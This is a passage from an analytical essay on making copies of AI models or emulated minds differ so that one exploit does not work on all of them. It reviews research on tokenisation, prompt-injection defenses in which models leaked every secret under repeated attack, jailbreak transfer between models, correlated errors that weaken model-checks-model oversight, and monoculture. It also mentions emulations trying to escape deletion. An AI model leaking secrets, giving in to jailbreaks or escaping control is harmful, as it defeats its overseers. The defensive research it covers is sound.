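Copies could also differ in how they split words. Before a language model reads a text, software breaks it into tokens, nearly always in the same way. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "revolution", which could be one token, four tokens (re, v, ol and ution) or ten letters. Unusual splits lowered the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model by 29.8% in one test. An 8-billion-parameter model lost between 1 and 5 percentage points on six general tests.

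Fine-tuning on random word splits made the smaller model much more reliable without lowering its accuracy on ordinary text. An owner could therefore train the template once and give every copy its own way of splitting words. But this training teaches the model to respond the same way however a word is split, so an exploit in plain words would probably still work on every copy. Steger and colleagues tested resistance to harmful splits, but not whether secret splits stop other exploits.

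### Compared with changing the mind

A setting is harder to keep secret if the mind can see it. An agent has to read its markers to use them, so an attacker can try to talk it into revealing them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defenses. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret they had been given, the first two within ten rounds. The only defense that held was ordinary software that checked the model's answers before sending them. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

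Gmail's network is not given its key, so no one could get the key just by asking the network. A copy couldn't recite the noise in its parameters either, but keeping that noise secret protects it less, because many exploits work without knowledge of the noise.

Settings that leak easily are also easy to replace. An owner can choose new markers for the next message without changing the copy's memories or skills. Replacing a key like Gmail's, however, requires retraining the network. New noise is quick to add, but the owner then has to test the new variant.

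Changes to the input also seem to carry less risk of making a copy useless. The agents with tagged data lost about three percentage points on ordinary tasks, whereas noise in the parameters can suddenly ruin a network. If a marker works badly, the owner can stop using it, but methods that require retraining can leave lasting changes.

The moral difference could be larger. Noise might leave an emulated person with something like brain damage, whereas a bad marker probably does no lasting harm. But software between a person and the world gives its owner a lot of power. A program that can change a caller's voice can also hide the news or change what friends say, and the copy might have no way to find out.

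### Exploits of form and exploits of meaning

Suppose all copies share a mind f, and a copy with secret setting k receives the message x as cₖ(x). If the copy understands everything perfectly through its setting, then

f(cₖ(x)) = f(x)

for every message, including every exploit. The setting can protect the copy only if it removes or changes something that the exploit needs and the copy's work doesn't.

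An exploit of form depends on the exact way a message arrives, while an exploit of meaning depends on the message's content. One rough test is whether the exploit would still work after an honest translator reworded the message. Changed bytes in a file, nonsense strings, forged markers and harmful word splits would mostly stop working. So would the doctored road sign, if the translator described the street in words.

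Emulated brains would also be vulnerable to the form of an input. In 1997 a flashing scene in a Pokémon cartoon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital, many with seizures. An emulation of someone prone to such seizures could be susceptible to the same pattern. Showing each copy the scene at a slightly different speed might protect some of them, but limiting the flashes would protect them all. Variation is most useful when the owner doesn't know which feature of the input is dangerous or can't remove it.

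Flattery, threats, false but plausible claims and bad arguments would all survive translation. The fake payment in the agent's list would too, since the agent has to read its payments to add them up. Poisoned training data might or might not survive, depending on whether the harm lies in what a lesson teaches or in an odd detail of how it is written.

Some exploits combine the two. If the payroll clerk's thousand copies received every call as a typed transcript, they wouldn't hear a caller cry or a fraudster imitate their mother. The caller could still write that three children will go hungry unless the payment goes out today. The copies would also be unable to recognize a familiar supplier's voice, which is useful evidence in many honest calls.

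Which details the owner can safely scramble depends on the copy's job. Random spelling changes hardly matter to a copy that answers questions about invoices, but they would make a proofreader useless. A copy that judges singers has to hear their voices unaltered. The more kinds of detail a job requires, the fewer the owner can scramble, so a general assistant would probably be harder to protect this way than a file classifier.

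The same limit appears in the transfer rate. Suppose 30% of the exploits that work on one copy depend only on meaning, and secret settings stop all the others from transferring. The transfer rate would be 0.3, however many copies had their own settings. An attacker who learned about the settings would switch to exploits that depend only on meaning, and nearly all of those would transfer.

Rules outside the mind can still limit the damage from an exploit of meaning. If software holds every large payment for a day, somebody has time to check the caller's story, even though the clerk may believe it. The owner could also give each copy a different secret limit on how much it can pay without approval. An attacker who learned one copy's limit wouldn't know the others', though small requests would still get through.

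## Why separately trained networks still resemble each other

The most thorough way to vary a template is to train every variant from scratch on different data. Even then, the variants would probably organize much of what they learn similarly, and some researchers expect this resemblance to grow as networks improve. If they are right, the most capable minds may be the hardest to diversify. Recent tests only partly support their prediction, and networks that resemble each other internally don't always share weaknesses.

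### Comparing networks whose units don't match

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces inside it. Separately trained networks have their units in different orders, so researchers can't usefully compare them unit by unit. Instead, they can measure how close any two inputs' representations are within each network, then check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

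The mutual nearest-neighbor score does this with short lists. For each input i, it takes the k closest other inputs in network A, N_A(i), and in network B, N_B(i). It then averages the share of neighbors that appear in both lists over all n inputs:

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose two networks process six photographs. Network A groups animals by family, while network B groups them by whether they are pets. The table lists each photograph's two nearest neighbors, closest first.

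| Photograph | Neighbors in A | Neighbors in B | Shared if k = 1 | Shared if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | lion, dog | dog, lion | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Lion | cat, wolf | wolf, cat | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Wolf | dog, lion | lion, dog | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Car | truck, dog | truck, cat | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Truck | car, lion | car, wolf | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

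With k = 2, the score is 5/6, or 0.83, mostly because both networks place animals apart from vehicles. With k = 1, it drops to 2/6, or 0.33, because the networks differ in which animals they place closest together. Unrelated networks would share some neighbors by chance and score k/(n − 1) on average, or 0.4 for k = 2 and 0.2 for k = 1.

The same method can compare an image network with a language model by giving one a set of pictures and the other their captions. Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, so it depends more on the overall layout.

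### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained for different goals and on different kinds of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough network could work out that world from either.

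Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also resembled vision models more closely. However, the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

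"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained networks resemble each other. Each task rules out representations that can't support it, so fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks. Small networks may be unable to reach the best representation and end up with different substitutes, while large ones can all reach it. Finally, a large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple ones, and there are fewer of those.

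For one family of training methods, they also work out where this convergence would lead in an idealized world. The similarity between two events a and b would approach, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the events occur close together in time. This depends only on the world, so it would be the same for a network that sees pictures and one that reads text. But the proof assumes that each kind of data preserves everything about the events, and real data doesn't. It is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech, for example.

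Huh and colleagues also accept that special-purpose systems might not converge, because a narrow job may allow shortcuts. That exception might help an owner diversify copies that only sort files, but copies that replace human workers would need to be good at many things.

### What remains after calibration

Large networks can get high similarity scores without being alike. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons. First, measures like CKA give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of units per layer relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely than with networks that have fewer layers.

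To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the data so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, then search for the best match again. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this many times and find a threshold c that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score s then becomes

(s − c)/(1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if c is 0.4, but stays at about 0.49 if c is 0.01.

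Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model. It reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. However, the networks didn't agree on how far away the neighbors were. The researchers conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the overall layout.

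You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this conclusion mixes up two differences between the measures. The nearest-neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. To separate the two differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they joined all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that appeared in both networks' trees. In all 204 pairs, the trees shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size.

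They then made both measures take distance into account. If a link has length d_A in one network and d_B in the other, after scaling, it counts as

exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts as 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost nothing when τ is 0.01. The table shows how much of the original calibrated score remained.

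| Strictness | Nearest neighbors | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter tests are bound to lower the similarity scores, but these tests also weakened the tendency of larger models to be more alike, which is a more informative result.

Both groups find that networks are much more alike in which inputs they group together than in the distances they place between inputs. The groups disagree about whether this similarity extends beyond small neighborhoods. You and colleagues have the better-controlled comparison, but their tree is less global than it sounds, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbor, which makes at least half of its links local. This may be partly why the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968.

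Both groups used only 1,024 pictures and captions, so an input's ten nearest neighbors made up about 1% of the collection. Two networks may share some of those neighbors only because both can tell animals from vehicles. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million inputs, which supply much closer neighbors, and the score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The paper also found that newer language models with better reasoning scores didn't continue to become more like vision models.

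Variants of one template would usually learn from the same kind of data, though, and Koepke and colleagues found that such networks stay much more alike. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. This suggests that separately trained variants would agree on many fine distinctions as well as broad ones.

### Similar models and shared exploits

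*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether more similar language models share more exploits. The study used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Its 10,329 test inputs combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests.

Each model answered every input ten times, and another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it would help someone who wanted to do harm. An input's strength against a model was its average score, and the input succeeded if its highest score was at least 0.5. To measure how similar two models were, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts and compared each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors in the two models. Their version of the score divides the number of neighbors on both lists by the number on either list,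 so two models that share half their neighbors score about 0.33 instead of 0.5.

They then measured how well an input's strength against one model predicted its success against another. The score is the probability that a random input that succeeded on the second model was stronger against the first than a random input that failed on the second. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. There are 380 ordered pairs of models, and they averaged the two directions for each pair.

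No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, giving 15 pairs. Some of the similar models were successive versions from one company, so they probably shared training data and safety methods as well as representations.

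This measure shows how useful practice on one model would be to an attacker choosing what to try on another, but it isn't a transfer rate. If thousands of inputs worked on the first model and only the 20 strongest against it also worked on the second, the measure would be 1, even though nearly all the exploits failed to transfer.

Strong transfer of attacks between dissimilar models is less surprising if some inputs are hard for every model, as in Eckhardt and Lee's account of software failures. Two language models could represent harmless prompts quite differently and still be vulnerable to the same few attack strategies.

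An owner could therefore use similarity on harmless prompts as a warning. If two variants score high, they probably share many exploits, and the owner can reject one without attacking either, but a low score isn't enough to approve them.

### How dissimilar networks can share a weakness

Two networks can have different representations and still give the same answer to every input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, give a short proof. Let φ(x) be the first network's representation of input x, and let w be the weights that turn it into an output. For any invertible matrix Q,

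w · φ(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

Suppose one network has representation φ(x) and output weights w, and a second has representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Their outputs match for every x, so an exploit that works on one always works on the other. Their similarity score might still be low despite this 100% transfer rate. For example, Q could make one unit's activity 100 times larger and its output weight 100 times smaller. Distances between the representations of different inputs would then depend almost entirely on that unit, and an input's nearest neighbors could change completely.

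Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how much a network's internal activity can vary without changing the labels it gives. They rearranged the internal activity of a network that recognizes handwritten digits until a plot of that activity for 1,024 images looked like two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

Different representations protect against an attacker who can tamper directly with a network's internal activity, but most outsiders can reach only a mind's input. Gupta and colleagues calculate that if the second representation is a random rotation of the first, the harm that carries over averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)) of the original, where H is the number of units. With 4,096 units, that is about 1%.

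Similar representations don't guarantee similar behavior. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared image classifiers trained on doctored images to resist attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, more strongly trained classifiers had more similar representations, but their answers agreed less often. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into an answer. On two other image collections, stronger training didn't consistently make the representations more alike.

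### Whether better minds have to be more alike

If good minds have to represent the world in nearly the same way, any variation large enough to stop exploits might make them worse. This follows only if their weaknesses come from the same representation that makes them good.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes how separately trained networks could share vulnerabilities. Networks store more concepts than they have units, so the patterns for different concepts overlap, and activating one concept slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many small overlaps to push a network toward the wrong answer. The overlaps depend partly on which concepts tend to occur together in the training data.

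In one set of experiments, small networks had to store more concepts than they had room for. When the concepts occurred independently, networks with different random starts packed them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the concepts occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the data linked all the concepts in a ring, every network arranged them in nearly the same order, and 98% transferred. In larger image classifiers, the pattern of overlaps between classes was also very similar across random starts, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99.

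The strongest argument that capable minds will share weaknesses is that they would all learn from the same world. Cats look like dogs, for example, so an efficient mind would represent them in similar ways. A variant that arranged its concepts differently might escape the shared weakness, but it would also fit the world less well.

Tolerance of noise may also make networks resemble each other. Braun and colleagues proved that the two-layer linear networks least affected by noise in their parameters all have the same similarities between their representations of inputs, and that the training data determine those similarities. An owner who chose templates that tolerate noise, in order to make noisy variants, might therefore get templates that are unusually alike.

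But the same work also shows that networks can perform well in some respects without being alike. Braun and colleagues' linear networks could do well on new inputs with many different representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen and Marconato (2025) proved that, for a broad family of models that includes language models, two models can come arbitrarily close to the best possible predictions and still have dissimilar representations. In their experiments with artificial data, wider networks tended to be more alike, so Huh and colleagues may be right about what usually happens, even though good predictions don't guarantee similarity.

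More capacity might also remove weaknesses instead of making minds share them. When Stevinson and colleagues gave their small networks enough room to store every concept separately, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. But they say that overlap between concepts is only one source of vulnerability, and a real mind is unlikely to have that much room.

Networks that agree about the world may still respond differently to the inputs an attacker would choose. If two variants each answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly, they can disagree on at most 2% of them. That limit doesn't apply to inputs that almost never occur in ordinary use, such as a photograph with carefully altered pixels. The variants could respond alike to all of those inputs or to none of them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the related point that networks that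 do the same task may each discard different details that the task doesn't need. An exploit that depends on such a detail could work on one network and fail on another.

The eight image classifiers in *What's in the box?!* support this reply, because they were accurate but few attacks transferred between them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) had already found that different models share many of the directions in which a small change to the input fools them. It also found cases where attacks didn't transfer, and suggested that models might be defended against transferred attacks even if they are easy to attack directly. As a rougher comparison, two people can agree about nearly everything they see in a street and still fall for different frauds, though variants of one person would start out much more alike.

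The reply is weaker for exploits that closely resemble honest input. If a forged invoice matches a genuine one in every detail a copy can see, any variant that rejects the forgery must also reject the genuine invoice, so more varied representations can't help. The copies could still differ in how often they phone the supplier to check, but the owner would have to pay for the time those calls take.

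## Errors that different AI models share

An owner who wants variety could use AI models from several companies instead of varying one template. This gives the most variation available at present, because each company chooses its own data, designs and training methods. But these models often make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might expect. Variants of one template would probably share even more mistakes, although nobody designed the companies' models to fail differently.

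### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two models whose mistakes are unrelated will both be right on 81% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, but on only 25% if each is right half the time. Raw agreement therefore makes accurate models look alike, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

A measure called error consistency corrects for this. Let c be the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

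e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is

(c − e)/(1 − e)

Error consistency is 0 if the models err together no more often than expected by chance, and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Suppose two models with 90% accuracy answer 100 questions. Both miss the same six, and each misses four that the other gets right. They are therefore both right or both wrong on 92 questions, so the observed agreement, c, is 0.92. The agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.82, which makes their error consistency 0.56. Two models with 50% accuracy and the same observed agreement would score 0.84.

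Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, whereas Goel and colleagues' measure counts them as disagreement and also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. A simpler measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions that both get wrong.

### How often models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the simpler approach on two collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. They also had 20 models rate how well resumes fit job descriptions, and the models' differences from human ratings were correlated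 too.

Models should agree on errors more often than random picking would predict, since some wrong options are more plausible than others, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. In the first collection, models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the second collection, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average shared about 5.5 points more of its errors, while coming from the same company added only 2.2 points.

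Different brand names don't guarantee different models, either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their stricter measure. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Faulty tests could explain part of this, since a wrong answer key makes good models appear to share an error when they all answered correctly.

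*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their errors on a mixture of tests had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. By the formula for the effective number of independent variants, any number of models from one developer would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent ones, and any number of models from different developers to at most 2.2. This assumes that every pair is equally correlated. Using the formula to predict resistance to attack also assumes that models fail together under attack as often as they make ordinary errors together, which nobody has shown.

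Chen also gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. But there seem to be some problems that every model fails, and averaging over pairs can obscure them.

Voting can't help with those problems, and it often fails even when some models know the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. On average, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

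### Choosing a model to check another

Owners often have one model check another's work, which fails if both accept the same false claim. Suppose the models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of false claims, with correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

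Researchers tested pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families, reading each model's judgments from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but how often both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows how this can happen. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both models accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Replacing one model with a checker that also accepts 20% but lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this rate to 8.2%. If the new checker accepts 26% of false claims instead, the rate goes back up to 9.8%, which cancels the benefit of its independence.

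Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked models about pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. An owner could easily run this test on variants, but it misses any case where both variants accept the false claim and reject the true one.

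### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 models and compared 25 in detail, using 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. Answers from different models scored between 71% and 82% on average for similarity in meaning. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

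Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will score high on similarity just because they share a topic. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic doesn't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

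More varied answers may not mean fewer shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could shorten their answers together, correcting for length and for how often each character appears. Texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of tests. After accounting for this measure, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not share fewer errors.

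Groups of five models chosen with this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the measure needs only samples of text, so an owner could use it to screen variants before running more expensive tests.

### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

Owners may not avoid harmful shared errors, because each may do better by using the best available model even if all of them would do better with more variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

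In a small made-up example, two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A coin toss decides which firm picks first, and each firm hires the applicant it ranks highest among those left. A ranking is either correct or exactly backward. Each firm's own panel ranks the applicants correctly 70% of the time, independently of the other firm's panel. An algorithm ranks them correctly 80% of the time but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows what a firm can expect to gain.

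| | It uses its own panel | It uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The other firm uses its own panel | 5.13 | 5.82 |
| The other firm uses the algorithm | 4.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, each expects 5.00, less than the 5.13 each would expect if both kept their panels. When the algorithm is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, neither firm hires the best applicant. With separate panels, both miss the best applicant only if both panels are wrong, which happens 9% of the time.

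The harm depends on the best applicant standing out. If the second applicant were worth 6, two separate panels would do worse than two firms sharing one equally accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise found that sharing hurts under some assumptions, makes no difference under others, and sometimes helps. The losses in their examples were small. In one, three firms each expected 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another the loss was about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

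Kim and colleagues tested the idea with real language models in a simulated job market. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the latest models from several companies. These models shared errors, but their accuracy made up for it. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

Employers of copied minds could face the same choice. If one emulated accountant is the best available, each firm has a reason to hire copies of it, even if every copy overlooks the same kind of fraud. Judging by the hiring models, ordinary mistakes alone might not make this very harmful. But the models leave out attackers, who could make the shared mistakes far more frequent.

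### People whom every system rejects

Shared errors can also harm the people the models judge. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divides the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly refuse 0.8% of applicants. If all three wrongly refuse 4%, the ratio is 5.

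They found that training systems on the same records usually produced a higher score than training them on different records from the same source, while error rates stayed almost the same. Building systems on one shared model had mixed effects. In tests on face photographs, systems trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on a shared model. Among systems built on a shared model, retraining all the weights led to fewer shared failures than adding only a new final layer. This gives an owner some reason to prefer more extensive fine-tuning when making variants.

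Later studies looked at hiring. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When the firms used randomly chosen language models, about 20% had none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied screening algorithms that employers actually used. With these algorithms, an applicant would have to apply for 25 jobs to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

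*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) responds to this objection by looking at who ends up with a job rather than who passes the first screening. If the number of jobs is fixed, more varied algorithms may only change who goes without one. In Kim and colleagues' market simulation, hired applicants got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it favored had more offers to choose from.

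That reply is weaker where nothing is scarce. If a thousand copies of one mind process insurance claims and all wrongly distrust the same honest claimant, asking for another copy won't help. A varied population would give that claimant a second chance, but it would also give fraudsters one.

### Where shared errors come from

Shared training data is one likely cause of these errors. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, notes that most leading models learn partly from the same public sources, such as Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), models can repeat factual errors from their training text, although later training removes some common misconceptions. An owner could use different data for each variant, but would have to train each one from scratch, and a mistake that most people make would probably appear in any large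 collection of text.

Shared training methods may also make models' errors more alike. Goel and colleagues found that the link between higher accuracy and more similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Monocultural Biases* cites research in which training on human ratings made models' outputs much more alike. An owner could have different people rate each variant's answers, which would cost far less than repeating all the training, but the variants might then differ in their values as well as their mistakes. Changing the architecture looks less promising, since Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that it may not be enough to vary models' errors.

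Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may also give similar answers because they learn from one another's output, but they couldn't test this because companies keep their training details private. An owner could prevent such learning by keeping each variant's writing out of the others' training data. This would only prevent new similarities, since variants of one template already share everything the template learned.

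Some questions are hard however a system is designed. Eckhardt and Lee used this to explain why separately written programs fail together, but it seems to explain only part of the errors that language models share. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each question. After allowing for difficulty, a majority vote of nine independent judges would have been right on about 94% of one set of questions. The nine actual models' majority vote was right on 72%, and difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall. Grouping questions more finely by difficulty explained more, but at least two thirds of the shortfall remained unexplained on every set. Questions that people find easy could still be hard for AI, so this measure may underestimate the effect of difficulty.

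*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100% across the questions. On many questions, then, the models seem to have shared a misconception, not just lacked knowledge.

Different people might provide more variety than different AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting is only one task, and these were older models, including GPT-4o. Still, an owner of emulations who could scan several people might get more protection by doing so than by altering copies of one person.

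### From ordinary errors to exploits

These studies count mistakes on questions that nobody wrote to trick a particular model, so their averages are a poor guide to the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for. Chen's 17 math problems are closer to the worst case because no model solved them.

Two models that miss the same math problems could still differ greatly in how easily someone could talk them into acting against their own aims, for example by revealing a password. Timm and colleagues found large differences between leading models, which suggests that resistance to attack depends heavily on safeguards. A company can strengthen these safeguards without making the model's ordinary errors any less common.

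An attacker could exploit some ordinary errors without searching for an attack. If most models misunderstand the same rule of Colombian law, a fraudster could write a contract that relies on the mistake and expect it to get past several companies' models. An owner could look for such errors by giving all the variants the same realistic cases and first checking those where the variants agree with each other but not with an expert. To test whether the variants share weaknesses to deliberate attacks, the owner would also have to tune attacks on some variants and try them on others.

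## The coordination that identical copies lose

Copies of one mind should find it unusually easy to work together because they think alike. Making them different loses some of that ease, even if every variant does its own job as well as the template would. The loss may be modest, since good teamwork depends heavily on organization. A group that coordinates too easily can also be dangerous.

### What copies gain from thinking alike

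If one of the thousand payroll clerks wonders how another copy would handle an odd invoice, it can ask itself what it would do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of how agents can model themselves and one another, describes this kind of prediction, in which an agent considers its own planned behavior and assumes that similar agents behave similarly in similar situations. This similarity also makes it easy to hand over work, because a clerk can leave notes in its own shorthand and the copy that takes over will understand them.

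Copies can also share training methods. Shulman points out that some ways of teaching an emulation might suit only that emulation's quirks. Such a method would work on all of its copies but not on unrelated emulations. The owner of a hundred variants would have to check which methods still worked on each one.

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company that replaces its 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive, though Patel is only 25% sure the essay is roughly right. Everyone would work for the company's profits, and exact copies could exchange their internal activity directly, with almost no misunderstanding. Separately trained variants probably couldn't do this, because they arrange their internal activity differently. They could still use words, and Patel suggests in a note that words may be better anyway, because a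 speaker has to pick out what matters.

Copies don't automatically share goals. If a clerk wants a promotion, each copy of that clerk wants it for itself. The largest gains in Shulman's paper come from emulations that would accept deletion for the sake of their group. Shulman expects self-concerned emulations to try to escape instead. Selfish copies know how each other think, but they can still have the same conflicts of interest as strangers.

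### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The prisoner's dilemma is a simple model of such a conflict. Two copies decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what one copy receives.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| It defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting pays more whatever the other copy does, but two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators get 3 each.

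Let q be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's expects to receive

3q if it cooperates, and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q if it defects

It therefore cooperates when 3q > 5 − 4q, or q > 5/7, which is about 71%. If q is 1, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. If q is 0.6, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting, so it defects. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and would fall to 5/8 if mutual cooperation were worth 4 instead of 3.

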